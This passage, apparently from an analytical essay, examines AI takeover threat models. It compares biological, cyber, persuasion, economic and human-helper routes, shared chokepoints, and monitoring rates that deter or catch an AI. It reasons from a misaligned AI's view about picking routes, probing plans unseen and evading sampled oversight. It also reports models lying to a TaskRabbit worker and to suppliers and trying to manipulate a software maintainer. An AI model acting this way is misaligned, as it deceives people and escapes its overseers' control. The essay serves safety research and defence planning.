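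The AI may also consider how much damage each route would do, not only its chance of success. Carlsmith points out that the value of a takeover depends on what is left to take over, and compares this to a country that could conquer its neighbour only by destroying the neighbour's people and infrastructure. Suppose a biological attack has a 0.10 chance of success but would do so much damage that success is worth only 70 to the AI, while hacking has a 0.08 chance and success is worth 100. The expected value is 7 for the biological attack and 8 for hacking, so the AI would choose hacking even if it could do both, and removing its virology capability would not lower the risk.

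Bier and Gutfraind found the same kind of mismatch in an example about airports. The defender protects Chicago's main airport because it has the most flights. The attacker chooses by city population and strikes Los Angeles, so protecting Chicago gains nothing. They also warn that protecting an attacker's favourite target can make things worse if the defender values the attacker's next choice more. Removing a domain could similarly push an AI towards a route that does more harm to people when the attempt fails.

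*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion with a different model. The AI receives a reward r at each step, and there is a small, fixed chance at each step that humans shut it down. It can end this risk by taking over, but doing so brings a one-time loss of reward. With a 1% chance of shutdown per step and a discount factor of 0.99, which means the AI cares a lot about the future, cooperation is worth about 50r and takeover is worth 99r minus the loss. The AI therefore takes over unless the loss exceeds about 49r.

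But Saklakov assumes that takeover always succeeds, so removing a domain could deter the AI only by making takeover use more resources. If takeover could fail, and failure were worth nothing to the AI, even an attempt that used no resources would need about a 51% chance of success to be worthwhile. An AI whose best route had a 10% chance would keep cooperating. Saklakov's result therefore applies mainly to AIs that are already powerful enough to be fairly sure of winning.

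### The costs of switching

The AI may need time to prepare a new route, which would give humans more chances to stop it. With Saklakov's 1% chance of shutdown per step, an AI that needed 50 steps to prepare its substitute would have a 61% chance of still running at the end. If the substitute then had a 0.08 chance of success, the overall chance would be about 0.05, and the residual share would fall from 0.8 to about 0.5. Defences might also improve in the meantime. But an AI that is already good at hacking might need hardly any preparation.

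Preparation may also expose the AI to detection. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) works through a similar problem for countries that have agreed to restrain their AI development. If a country secretly breaks the agreement, inspectors catch it with probability

1 − e^(−mw)

where m is the average number of findings per month and w is the number of months the country needs to get ahead. In one example the country needs 12 months, and a 32% chance of catching it is just enough to make cheating no better than cooperating. Cheating would still succeed 68% of the time, but the country has enough to lose that the gamble isn't worth it. If it needed 24 months and inspections stayed the same, the chance of catching it would rise to about 54%. A slower substitute could deter an AI in the same way, provided that people were monitoring it and that discovery would cost it something.

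Deterrence takes much less monitoring than prevention. By the same formula, cutting a 12-month breakout's chance of success to 10% would take about six times as many findings per month as deterring it. If people are wrong about the AI's goals and it tries anyway, the monitoring meant to deter it would still leave it a 68% chance of success.

The AI is also uncertain about its chances. It chooses between routes using its own estimates, and after losing its preferred route it may have to rely on one it understands less well. This uncertainty does not always protect people, because the AI may be able to resolve it. Suppose the AI thinks its substitute is equally likely to have a 0.14 or a 0.02 chance of success. The average is 0.08, below the threshold of 0.09, so it does not try. If it could quietly find out which was true, it would try whenever the chance was 0.14, which would happen half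 the time, and the risk would rise from zero to 0.07. Restricting an AI's opportunities to test its plans could therefore matter as much as removing the domain. An overconfident AI might also make an attempt that was almost certain to fail and still hurt people.

### Where the model fails

The most serious weakness is that developers may not know all the routes, which is the problem behind Carlsmith's worry about unforeseeable strategies. Suppose they think they face one standout route at 0.10 and four at 0.01, but have missed another at 0.07. They would calculate a residual share of 0.1 when the true figure was 0.7. If the missing route were better than any on their list, removing the standout route would achieve nothing against an AI that knew of the missing one. Missing a route can make removal look more useful than it is, but never less useful. However, an unknown route matters only if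 the AI thinks of it, and a weaker AI might miss it too.

Attempts may not be independent either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that routes to catastrophe need not be independent, mutually exclusive or equally likely. If one failure led humans to shut the AI down, it would get only one attempt, and the calculation with the best route would apply. Attempts might also fail together because the AI is less capable than it believed, or because the first attempt alerts defenders. Its chance of success across all five closely matched routes would then be below 0.25. But if a failed attempt still brought in money or information, later attempts would be more likely to succeed. Tan and colleagues allow for some of this. Their attacker can return to an earlier target after failing elsewhere, but is locked out of a target after too many failures.

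The model also covers only one AI at a time. Carlsmith says there is a "global vulnerability condition" when humans stay in power only because they successfully restrict what AIs can do, or because AIs with a real chance of taking over choose not to. The vulnerability would be local if an AI could interfere with its own training but not escape or take over. He thinks the default path to superintelligence leads to global vulnerability of some kind.

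Carlsmith distinguishes cases where taking power would be easy, meaning very likely to succeed, from cases where it would not. He treats the number of available paths as a separate matter, though he expects ease and many paths to go together. If an AI had one route with a 0.95 chance of success and no other above 0.02, taking power would be easy, but removing that route would be extremely valuable. If it had ten routes at 0.95, removing one would make almost no difference.

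Global vulnerability may also involve several AIs, which might go rogue without helping each other. If ten AIs each made one independent attempt with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 65%. Removing the best route from all of them, so that each had an 8% chance, would lower this only to 57%. Copies of one model would probably not be independent, since they would tend to make the same choices and mistakes.

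AIs might instead coordinate, but they would have to communicate without humans noticing and, if they had different goals, share what they won. Suppose an AI would get only half, so that G fell from 100 to 50. Its threshold would double from 0.09 to 0.18, and it might no longer think an attempt worthwhile. However, coordination would also let AIs pool their skills. If one company removed virology from its model and a competitor did not, the two models together would still have the biological route.

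## What are the main routes, and how far could each one go alone?

The probabilities above were illustrative, but researchers have tested many of the skills the five routes require. Their results give some idea of how far an AI could get with each route alone, and where it would need help from another. In most of these tests the AI was following instructions, so the results are evidence about its ability, not its motives.

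### The biological route

A pathogen could give an AI leverage or remove its opponents, but the AI would need something else to gain lasting control, because a pathogen cannot run a power station or govern a country. An AI could threaten an attack and demand something in return, such as more computers or a promise not to shut it down. This would work only if people believed the threat, and they would then have a very strong reason to find and destroy the AI. Alternatively, it could carry out an attack to weaken the governments and companies that might stop it. But today's AI systems run on hardware that people build, power and repair, so an AI that killed those people might soon stop running too.

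AI models already know a great deal of biology, judging by written tests. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested an OpenAI model with its filters for hazardous biological requests turned off (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). The model beat every earlier model on three of the four knowledge tests. It was also good at longer computer tasks, such as reproducing biological AI tools from published descriptions.

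More recent models can do some design work as well. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described how the company's general-purpose models design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Biologists usually use specialised models for this. A protein that sticks to a chosen target can be the starting point for a drug. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), gives the results of two experiments. In the first, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins for five targets, then specialised models supplied the sequences and picked which designs to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) stuck to their target, including at least one for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model, had reported 19%. In the second, GPT-6 redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that grip their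 targets, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) still worked.

The comparison with RFdiffusion is loose because the two groups ran separate experiments. The skills involved are also medical, and a protein that sticks to a target is very far from being a weapon. Still, a general model did much of a job that used to require a specialised one, which suggests that an AI may come to depend less on specialised tools. The model still depended on people for the laboratory work, which OpenAI did with Onava, a protein company.

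The usual objection to the biological route is that laboratory work is hard and much of the skill is manual. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps novices with this work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

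AI was more useful for getting part of the way. The AI group had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps Hong and colleagues tracked, and 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Even so, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the people using AI became less convinced over the eight weeks that it was helping.

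The trial is only indirect evidence about a misaligned AI. Its participants used models from mid-2025 and had to work out what to ask. An AI following its own plan would give the instructions itself, and it would probably look for an experienced biologist instead of a student. But the participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, unlimited attempts and nobody trying to stop them. The objection therefore seems right, as far as it goes, that hands-on skill is a serious obstacle and that better written advice does not remove it. The obvious way around it is to recruit someone who already has the skill, so the biological route depends heavily on human helpers.

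### The cyber route

Hacking could let an AI get money, disable controls and read its opponents' plans. It could also let the AI copy itself onto machines outside its developer's control, so that switching off the original would no longer stop it. No other route protects an AI from shutdown so directly. However, copies of the largest models would need many specialised chips, and the owners of those chips may notice that someone else is using them.

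A hacker has to find a weakness in a piece of software and then work out how to exploit it. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) looks at these two skills separately, using public evidence on Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured how well a model exploits weaknesses. On the combined results, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

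The evidence on finding weaknesses was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded serious weaknesses was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the programme included up to $100 million of free use, so the rise may have come partly from more searching and not only from a better model. In curl, a heavily checked code library whose maintainers had already been using other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was perhaps as good as an elite human researcher at finding weaknesses, but that earlier models had already been very good.

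OpenAI has since released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, which it says reaches the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework. Without its usual safeguards, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test based on 41 real weaknesses in the part of a web browser that runs programs. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%. On ExploitGym, which has 898 weaknesses, Astra succeeded 42.4% of the time. The highest possible score on that test is probably around 65%, because some of the weaknesses do not allow the kind of attack the test requires.

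A real attack may involve moving through a whole network as well as exploiting one weakness. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. In one simulation, Mythos Preview took over the network in three of its ten attempts, which no other model had done. But the institute could not tell whether the model could do much against well-defended systems, as the journalist Tom Quinn reported. Early users also found that people still had to direct such models and check their work, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July show that models do not always need this help, since its models got into real organisations without anyone meaning them to.

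Criminals can do harm without the strongest models. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes how attackers were using AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined automated hacking tools with cheap open models, and one such tool was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission. The tools found no new kinds of weakness, but they were fast, thorough and cheap. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect. The agency thought ordinary good security would prevent nearly everything it had seen, but warned that future tools might be stealthier.

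A misaligned AI could therefore find plenty of badly defended organisations to steal from. The targets that matter most for takeover, such as military networks and the developer's own servers, are probably better defended, though there is less evidence about them. Access is also hard to keep, because defenders who notice an intruder can change passwords, wipe machines or unplug them. By itself, the cyber route could plausibly give an AI money and independence from its developer. To hold power for long, the AI would also need people to keep its hardware running and stop others from disconnecting it.

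### The persuasion route

An AI could use other people's authority by persuading them. A manager can buy more computers, an official can drop a safety rule, and voters can elect someone who wants to give AI more control. These people would be acting within their rights, so it might not be obvious that anything had gone wrong. But the AI would have to reach them first, and it would lose its influence if they changed their minds.

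AI is already very good at changing opinions in short written conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders. In the first of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the topics and had paid time to prepare. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

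The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues then let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, which narrowed the gap slightly. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a human, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones, so a misaligned AI would not need to tell the truth to persuade people.

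AI could also persuade people to give away small sums. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. These effects faded. After five to ten months, AI's effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers found no effect on donations after about four and a half months.

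These participants had agreed to discuss a particular subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use. They divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used an ordinary chatbot. Another used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point after eight weeks. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

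The two papers measured opinion differently, so the 21 points should not be compared with Hackenburg and colleagues' 12.9, but their results are consistent. AI can be very persuasive when someone has a whole conversation with it about the subject, but it has little effect when it slips arguments into conversations about other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an open debate.

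There are other reasons to doubt that an AI could persuade a whole country. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models were more persuasive than ordinary campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that such results have not carried over to the real world, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that influencing people in the real world may be much harder than persuading them in a study. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves point out that people have limited attention, and that reaching more people can matter more than being more persuasive to each one.

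A shift of 1 point could still decide a close election if an AI achieved it among millions of users. To do that, copies of the AI would have to push in the same direction for weeks without anybody noticing. A campaign on that scale would be fairly easy to discover if researchers compared the chatbot's answers on the same subject.

An AI may do better to focus on persuading a few people with power over it. If an engineer asked it whether a new system was safe, the AI would not have to wait for the topic to come up, as the covert chatbot did, and it might need to influence only one decision before the effect wore off. The engineer would, however, have colleagues to consult and good reason to be suspicious, unlike most people in a survey. This still seems a more promising plan for an AI than mass persuasion, and the evidence against mass persuasion does little to rule it out, because none of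 these experiments tests that situation.

### The economic route

With money, an AI could buy computing power, hire people without deceiving them, pay for lobbying, or buy companies. But ownership depends on the law. An AI cannot normally open a bank account in its own name, so it would need a person or a company to hold its money, and a court could freeze the account.

In one early test, an AI running a business lost money. In Project Vend, which Anthropic ran in 2025 with the testing company Andon Labs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message, while people did the physical work. Employees talked it into giving discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. The value of the business fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

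AI has done better in simulations. In Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. In the original 2025 version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one human who tried it. Its results were erratic, and in some runs it misunderstood a delivery or a fee and never recovered. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had made about $8,000 over a simulated year in a newer version of the test. Andon Labs had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and it lied to suppliers and promised a refund that it never paid.

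These sums are tiny compared with the billions of dollars that a large AI data centre costs. It is also easier to make a profit in a simulation than in a real market, where competitors may have equally good AIs. Running a thousand vending machines would not give an AI much power, and it would have to find a thousand places whose owners wanted one. The tests do show that models have become better at keeping a business going over a long period, which any larger enterprise would require.

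Theft might be quicker. Anthropic built a test from 405 smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically, that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. The models had to find a way to rob them again in a simulation. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had together found ways to steal $4.6 million from contracts robbed after the models' training data ended. By the time of Epoch AI's review, Mythos Preview had exploited every weakness that Anthropic tested. These results overstate what the models could steal from a contract chosen at random, because every contract in the test had an exploitable weakness. Even so, the sums are far larger than any in the shopkeeping tests, and the AI would be using its hacking skills to get the money.

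An AI might also earn wages. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that people linked to governments have used AI to create false identities and get jobs as IT workers at Western companies. People were in charge of those schemes and presumably kept the pay, but a misaligned AI that could do the work might use the same method if it found someone to pass the identity checks and receive the money.

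The economic route alone looks slow and dependent on the law. It would be more dangerous if companies had already handed much of their business to AI systems, because an AI could then control a lot of money without owning it. Tests so far have involved much smaller responsibilities, so they are weak evidence of how an AI would behave in that position.

### The human-helper route

People could do things for an AI that it can't do itself because it is software, such as carrying equipment, signing contracts, renting buildings and working in a laboratory. Some might know they were working for an AI, and others might think they had an ordinary remote employer. Tadepalli points out that an AI could get people to act for it before it could act in the world by itself.

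The best-known case of an AI hiring someone is from 2023, when outside testers working with GPT-4 before its release had it recruit a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to block bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it was a person with poor eyesight. The testers gave it a lot of help, including operating the website, so the case is better evidence that a model could lie to a helper than that it could hire one alone.

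A case from summer 2026 is more worrying because nobody had asked the model to involve another person. AISI describes a model that, during a cybersecurity challenge, tried to manipulate the human maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The model sought help only with a narrow task, but this is a small example of an AI turning to a person in the middle of a hacking job.

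Some people might help an AI because they are fond of it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they had lost a friend or companion, and OpenAI brought the old model back for paying customers within days. There is no sign that GPT-4o organised the protest, which makes it more striking that people campaigned to keep the model running. However, writing angry posts is much easier than breaking the law, and presumably very few of these users would have helped an AI to harm anyone.

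Any helper might also report the AI. If each has a 5% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that nobody reports it is about 77% with five helpers (0.95⁵) and about 36% with 20. The AI could reduce this risk by dividing the work into harmless-looking pieces and telling each person very little, but that works best for simple jobs. Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that beginners would often fail at difficult laboratory work even with an AI's advice, while an expert would be more likely to notice what the work was for.

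An AI could avoid some of this by finding people who already shared its immediate aims, such as a criminal gang, an extremist group or politicians who wanted to seize power. They might keep its secrets out of self-interest, but they would also have their own plans and might turn on the AI once they no longer needed it. Such a partnership could be very dangerous even if the AI never controlled its partners.

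### What each route needs from the others

On current evidence, an AI could get furthest without help by hacking. It would get much less far alone on the biological route, which depends on human helpers for the laboratory work and on some other source of power afterwards. An AI that lost the biological route would still have everything in the last four rows of the table.

| Route | What it gives the AI | What it lacks alone | Which other routes could help |
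|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | A threat to bargain with, or a way to weaken opponents | Skilled hands, and control after an attack | Human helpers for the laboratory work; money to pay them; hacking or persuasion to gain control |
| Cyber | Access to systems, stolen money, and copies beyond the developer's reach | Legal authority, and hardware that people will keep running | Money to rent computers; human helpers to maintain them; persuasion to win official approval |
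| Persuasion | Favourable decisions by people with authority | Access to the right people, and influence that lasts | Hacking for private information; money for publicity; human helpers to make introductions |
| Economic | Computing power, labour and property | Legal ownership, and a quick way to make large sums | Human helpers to hold accounts; hacking to steal money; persuasion to attract customers and investors |
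| Human helpers | Physical work, legal identities and practical skills | Loyalty, secrecy, and a reason for people to help | Money for wages; persuasion to recruit people; hacking for material to blackmail them |

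## Do the routes share steps that could be blocked?

Whichever route an AI takes, it will probably need some of the same things. An AI that has robbed a bank, taken over a data centre or released a pathogen still needs electricity, working chips and somebody to repair them. If every route depends on a few shared steps, such as getting power and chips, people could guard those steps and worry less about which dangerous subjects a model knows. But a capable enough AI might find a way around any step people think to guard. Writers on AI risk disagree about which is more likely, and much of their disagreement comes from different assumptions about how capable the AI would be.

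### Hardware, power and hands

A plan that begins on a computer eventually has to reach the physical world. An AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its power supply, so one that wanted to outlive humanity would first have to build robots, along with the mines, factories and power plants that keep robots and computers working. This would be slow and hard to hide, since robots would have to build more robots and the AI would need its own chip factories. People who noticed in time could bomb its data centres or cut off their electricity. Microscopic machines that copy themselves from raw materials might let an AI build an industry in secret within weeks, but nobody has made such machines and many people doubt that they are possible.

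Perhaps the AI could attack first and build afterwards. A single surviving robot, controlled from a server with solar panels on the roof, might build a second robot out of car parts, and the two could then build more. Rooftop panels last 25 to 30 years. Chips would be harder to replace, although an AI could make them using slower and simpler methods than today's manufacturers, who have to compete on cost. Still, a robot made of car parts would probably be clumsier than the one that built it, and with so few machines a single accident could end the project. An AI that was able to wait would do better to attack only once it no longer needed people.

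The AI might not have to hide its preparations, either. Companies want robots that can run factories and data centres, and many would gladly buy them from an AI or build them to its designs. The AI would still have to complete the step, but people would help it.

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a discussion between Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written a lot about robots. Cotra calls an AI "self-sufficient" if it could keep growing its own population, with its own mines, factories and robots, after every human had died. She thinks such an AI will more likely than not exist within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

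Cotra thinks that today's humanoid robots mainly lack good enough software, which progress in AI could supply. Lee thinks they also lack good hands, durability and cheap repairs. He gives the example of Starship, whose small delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier but still had not. He also thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because the workers never wrote down much of what they knew. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on these tasks because it is profitable, and that AIs may also become good at learning unfamiliar jobs by trial and error. Lee's delivery robots are rather weak evidence about chip factories, since he attributes their slow spread partly to thin profits, while chip makers are struggling to meet demand.

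Self-sufficiency matters most for extinction, which is harder to achieve than takeover. *Yes, RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), by the Existential Risk Observatory, cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and led the country to surrender. That figure leaves out the soldiers who died in the invasion, and Germany had an army in the country to enforce the surrender. An AI without an army would need some other way to make people obey. Still, the paper is right that conquerors rarely have to kill most of the people they conquer. Once in control, an AI could also take as long as it liked over anything it wanted to do next.

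Such an AI could use people in place of robots. Cotra and Lee discuss an AI that directs workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. Cotra suggests a few thousand people might be enough if robots did the rest. Lee thinks it would take far more, probably tens of millions, because somebody would have to be at every mine, forest and telephone pole where a robot got stuck.

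An AI seeking lasting control therefore needs either a robot workforce or a large number of people who follow its instructions. Relying on people would expose it to strikes and sabotage, but only if the workers knew who they were working for. Many people already follow instructions from a computer system at work without asking who wrote them.

### RAND's three scenarios

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a report on whether AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They considered nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

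They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone. The nine nuclear powers have more than 12,000 warheads, but people live too far apart for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland. They were more worried about pathogens, but even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of diseases could probably come closer to killing everyone, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

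In the third scenario, the team found that ordinary climate change would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, but that a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could. The team thought this might disprove its hypothesis. However, The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, notes that the team could not say what an AI would contribute.

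Vermeer's team also listed four things an AI would need in any of these scenarios. It would have to aim at extinction, control key physical systems such as weapons or chemical plants, persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it did, and keep running without human maintainers. The team concluded that the AI would fail if it lacked any one of these. This is good evidence that the routes share steps, because the three disasters are very different but have the same requirements.

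RAND's three scenarios cannot show what a fourth would require, though. The Existential Risk Observatory asks why an advanced AI would limit itself to the methods RAND chose. One reader replied that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that critics should name a strategy RAND missed. That is a fair request, but critics could fail to name one even if it exists.

Only two of the four requirements for extinction clearly apply to takeover as well. An AI can take control without aiming to kill everyone, and it can use people as maintainers while they survive. It still needs some control over physical systems and some human help, though more of one may reduce its need for the other.

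### Defences against each route

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argues that people might be able to block the routes even if a superintelligent AI tried them. He is responding to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its worse ending, an alliance of AIs spends about three months covering the land with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons that spread quietly through the world's cities, and drones kill the survivors. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though medicine has already cured cancer.

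Buterin thinks cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, instant testing by a factor of 3 and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, which together make a factor of 18. A disease that each patient would otherwise pass to 15 people would then pass to fewer than one on average, and would die out. The figures are rough guesses, and Buterin admits that a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous. But air filters work against a whole class of pathogens, so people could install them without knowing which one an AI would choose. He adds that a high chance of an attack partly failing might deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose.

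Buterin is also optimistic about defending against hacking, because if everyone has AI that finds weaknesses, developers can use it to fix their software before releasing it. His evidence for this trend is thin, since it comes from a graph he had an AI research tool compile. Mythos Preview found few weaknesses in curl, which fits his view, but few programs have been checked as much as curl. To protect people from persuasion by AI, he wants them to have their own AI systems that check what other AIs tell them. He thinks it might be enough at first to give these to the politicians, officials and programmers who make the most important decisions.

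In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that careful preparation could foil any particular strategy, including biological weapons. But he expects one company or alliance to be too far ahead by then. He thinks defenders whose AI was six months behind would probably lose, because the stronger AI could find something they had missed or sabotage their defences. The researcher Tom Davidson replied that six months should not matter much if an AI needs years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover.

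Another commenter, Abram Demski, pointed out that in this scenario the defences would have to come from the same AIs they were supposed to stop. Those AIs could fail to invent the important ones, or design them badly. Davidson suggested asking an AI for its 50 best ideas for defences and comparing them with a list that human experts drew up separately. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, that would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that people would ever agree on what such an omission meant.

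Buterin's defences therefore depend on there being several strong AIs, at least one of which is on people's side. He says much the same, and it is partly why he opposes building a single dominant AI.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that listing routes and defences is the wrong approach. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes the chess comparison in their book. Someone playing Stockfish, a very strong chess program, cannot predict its moves but can be sure of losing. Yudkowsky and Soares think people can be equally sure of losing to a superintelligence. They extend this to an AI no cleverer than a "moderately genius human", because it could copy itself, think faster and work without rest. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* makes a similar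 case about hundreds of millions of copies of a human-level AI.

On this view, a list of blocked routes includes only the routes its writers could imagine. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, compares the situation to 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible but had no concrete idea of what the weapons would look like. A military planner who, ten years earlier, had tried to list every way to destroy a city would have left out the atomic bomb.

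The comparison with chess is weak in one respect, because both chess players start with the same pieces. Stockfish would lose to an ordinary club player if it had only a king. Similarly, an AI confined to its developer's computers has very few resources, however skilled it is. Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin is more careful here, because it describes an AI that already has the trust of its company and the US government, and so has both greater skill and a stronger position.

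A chess player who cannot guess Stockfish's next move still knows that it has to attack the king to win. An AI's route to power could be just as hard to predict and still require electricity, hardware, and robots or people to maintain the hardware. But nobody has a rulebook for the real world, so it is harder to know what an AI would need. Electricity and some kind of hardware seem safe to assume. Robots are less certain, because an AI might invent something else that does the same job.

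Carlsmith worries about "superhuman strategies", which are plans that people could not have thought of or could not recognise. Guarding a shared step works fairly well against surprising plans, because inspectors don't need to know how the AI reached that step. They do need to recognise the AI's activity when they see it. If an AI bought chips through several ordinary-looking companies, inspectors might watch every purchase and see nothing wrong.

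Checking also takes time and money, so overseers may be able to check only some of an AI's actions. Suppose they check one action in ten and would recognise a harmful one. If the AI's plan takes five harmful actions, the chance that they check none of them is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If it takes 50, the chance is about 0.5%. A long project such as building a robot industry would therefore be much easier to catch than a short one. But Carlsmith warns that an AI could do all its harm in a short burst and finish before anyone responded.

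He thinks that restricting AIs below superintelligence is one of humanity's most promising options. If people could detect every strategy an AI was capable of, the problem of superhuman strategies, in his sense, would disappear. People would probably need trustworthy superhuman help to block a superintelligence.

The two sides are partly talking about different AIs. Lee's points about mines and repairs are strongest for an AI of roughly human ability, while Yudkowsky and Soares are most convincing about a far more capable one. AIs below superintelligence are therefore the most likely to depend on a few shared steps, and they are also the ones for which removing a capability is an option. Carlsmith cautions that AI abilities are uneven. A model with ordinary skill at most things might still be superhuman at hacking and find an unexpected way around a blocked step.

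### Four takeover stories, step by step

Published takeover stories roughly show which steps their authors consider necessary. Besides *AI 2027*, these stories include a general sequence that AI Frontiers takes from Yudkowsky and Soares. The AI first pays or blackmails people to act for it, then hacks the systems that run critical infrastructure, and finally gains control of machinery and robots.

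80,000 Hours retells two older stories. In the first, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a single AI behaves perfectly in every test, so its developers connect it to the internet. It makes everyone richer while secretly preparing something like a biological or chemical weapon, and one day everybody dies. In the second, from Paul Christiano, governments and companies tell many AIs to improve things that are easy to measure, such as the number of complaints about the police. The AIs get better at improving these numbers without improving what people care about. People hand over more and more work, until they can no longer understand or correct the systems that run their society.

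| Step | *AI 2027*, worse ending | Yudkowsky and Soares | Bostrom | Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People help the AI or give it power | Yes | Yes, for pay or under blackmail | Yes | Yes |
| The AI hides its aims | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Partly |
| The AI hacks other systems | Not central | Yes | Not specified | Possibly, at the end |
| The AI controls machines or infrastructure | Yes | Yes | Implied | Yes |
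| The AI uses a biological or chemical weapon | Yes | Not required | Yes, as one possibility | Not required |

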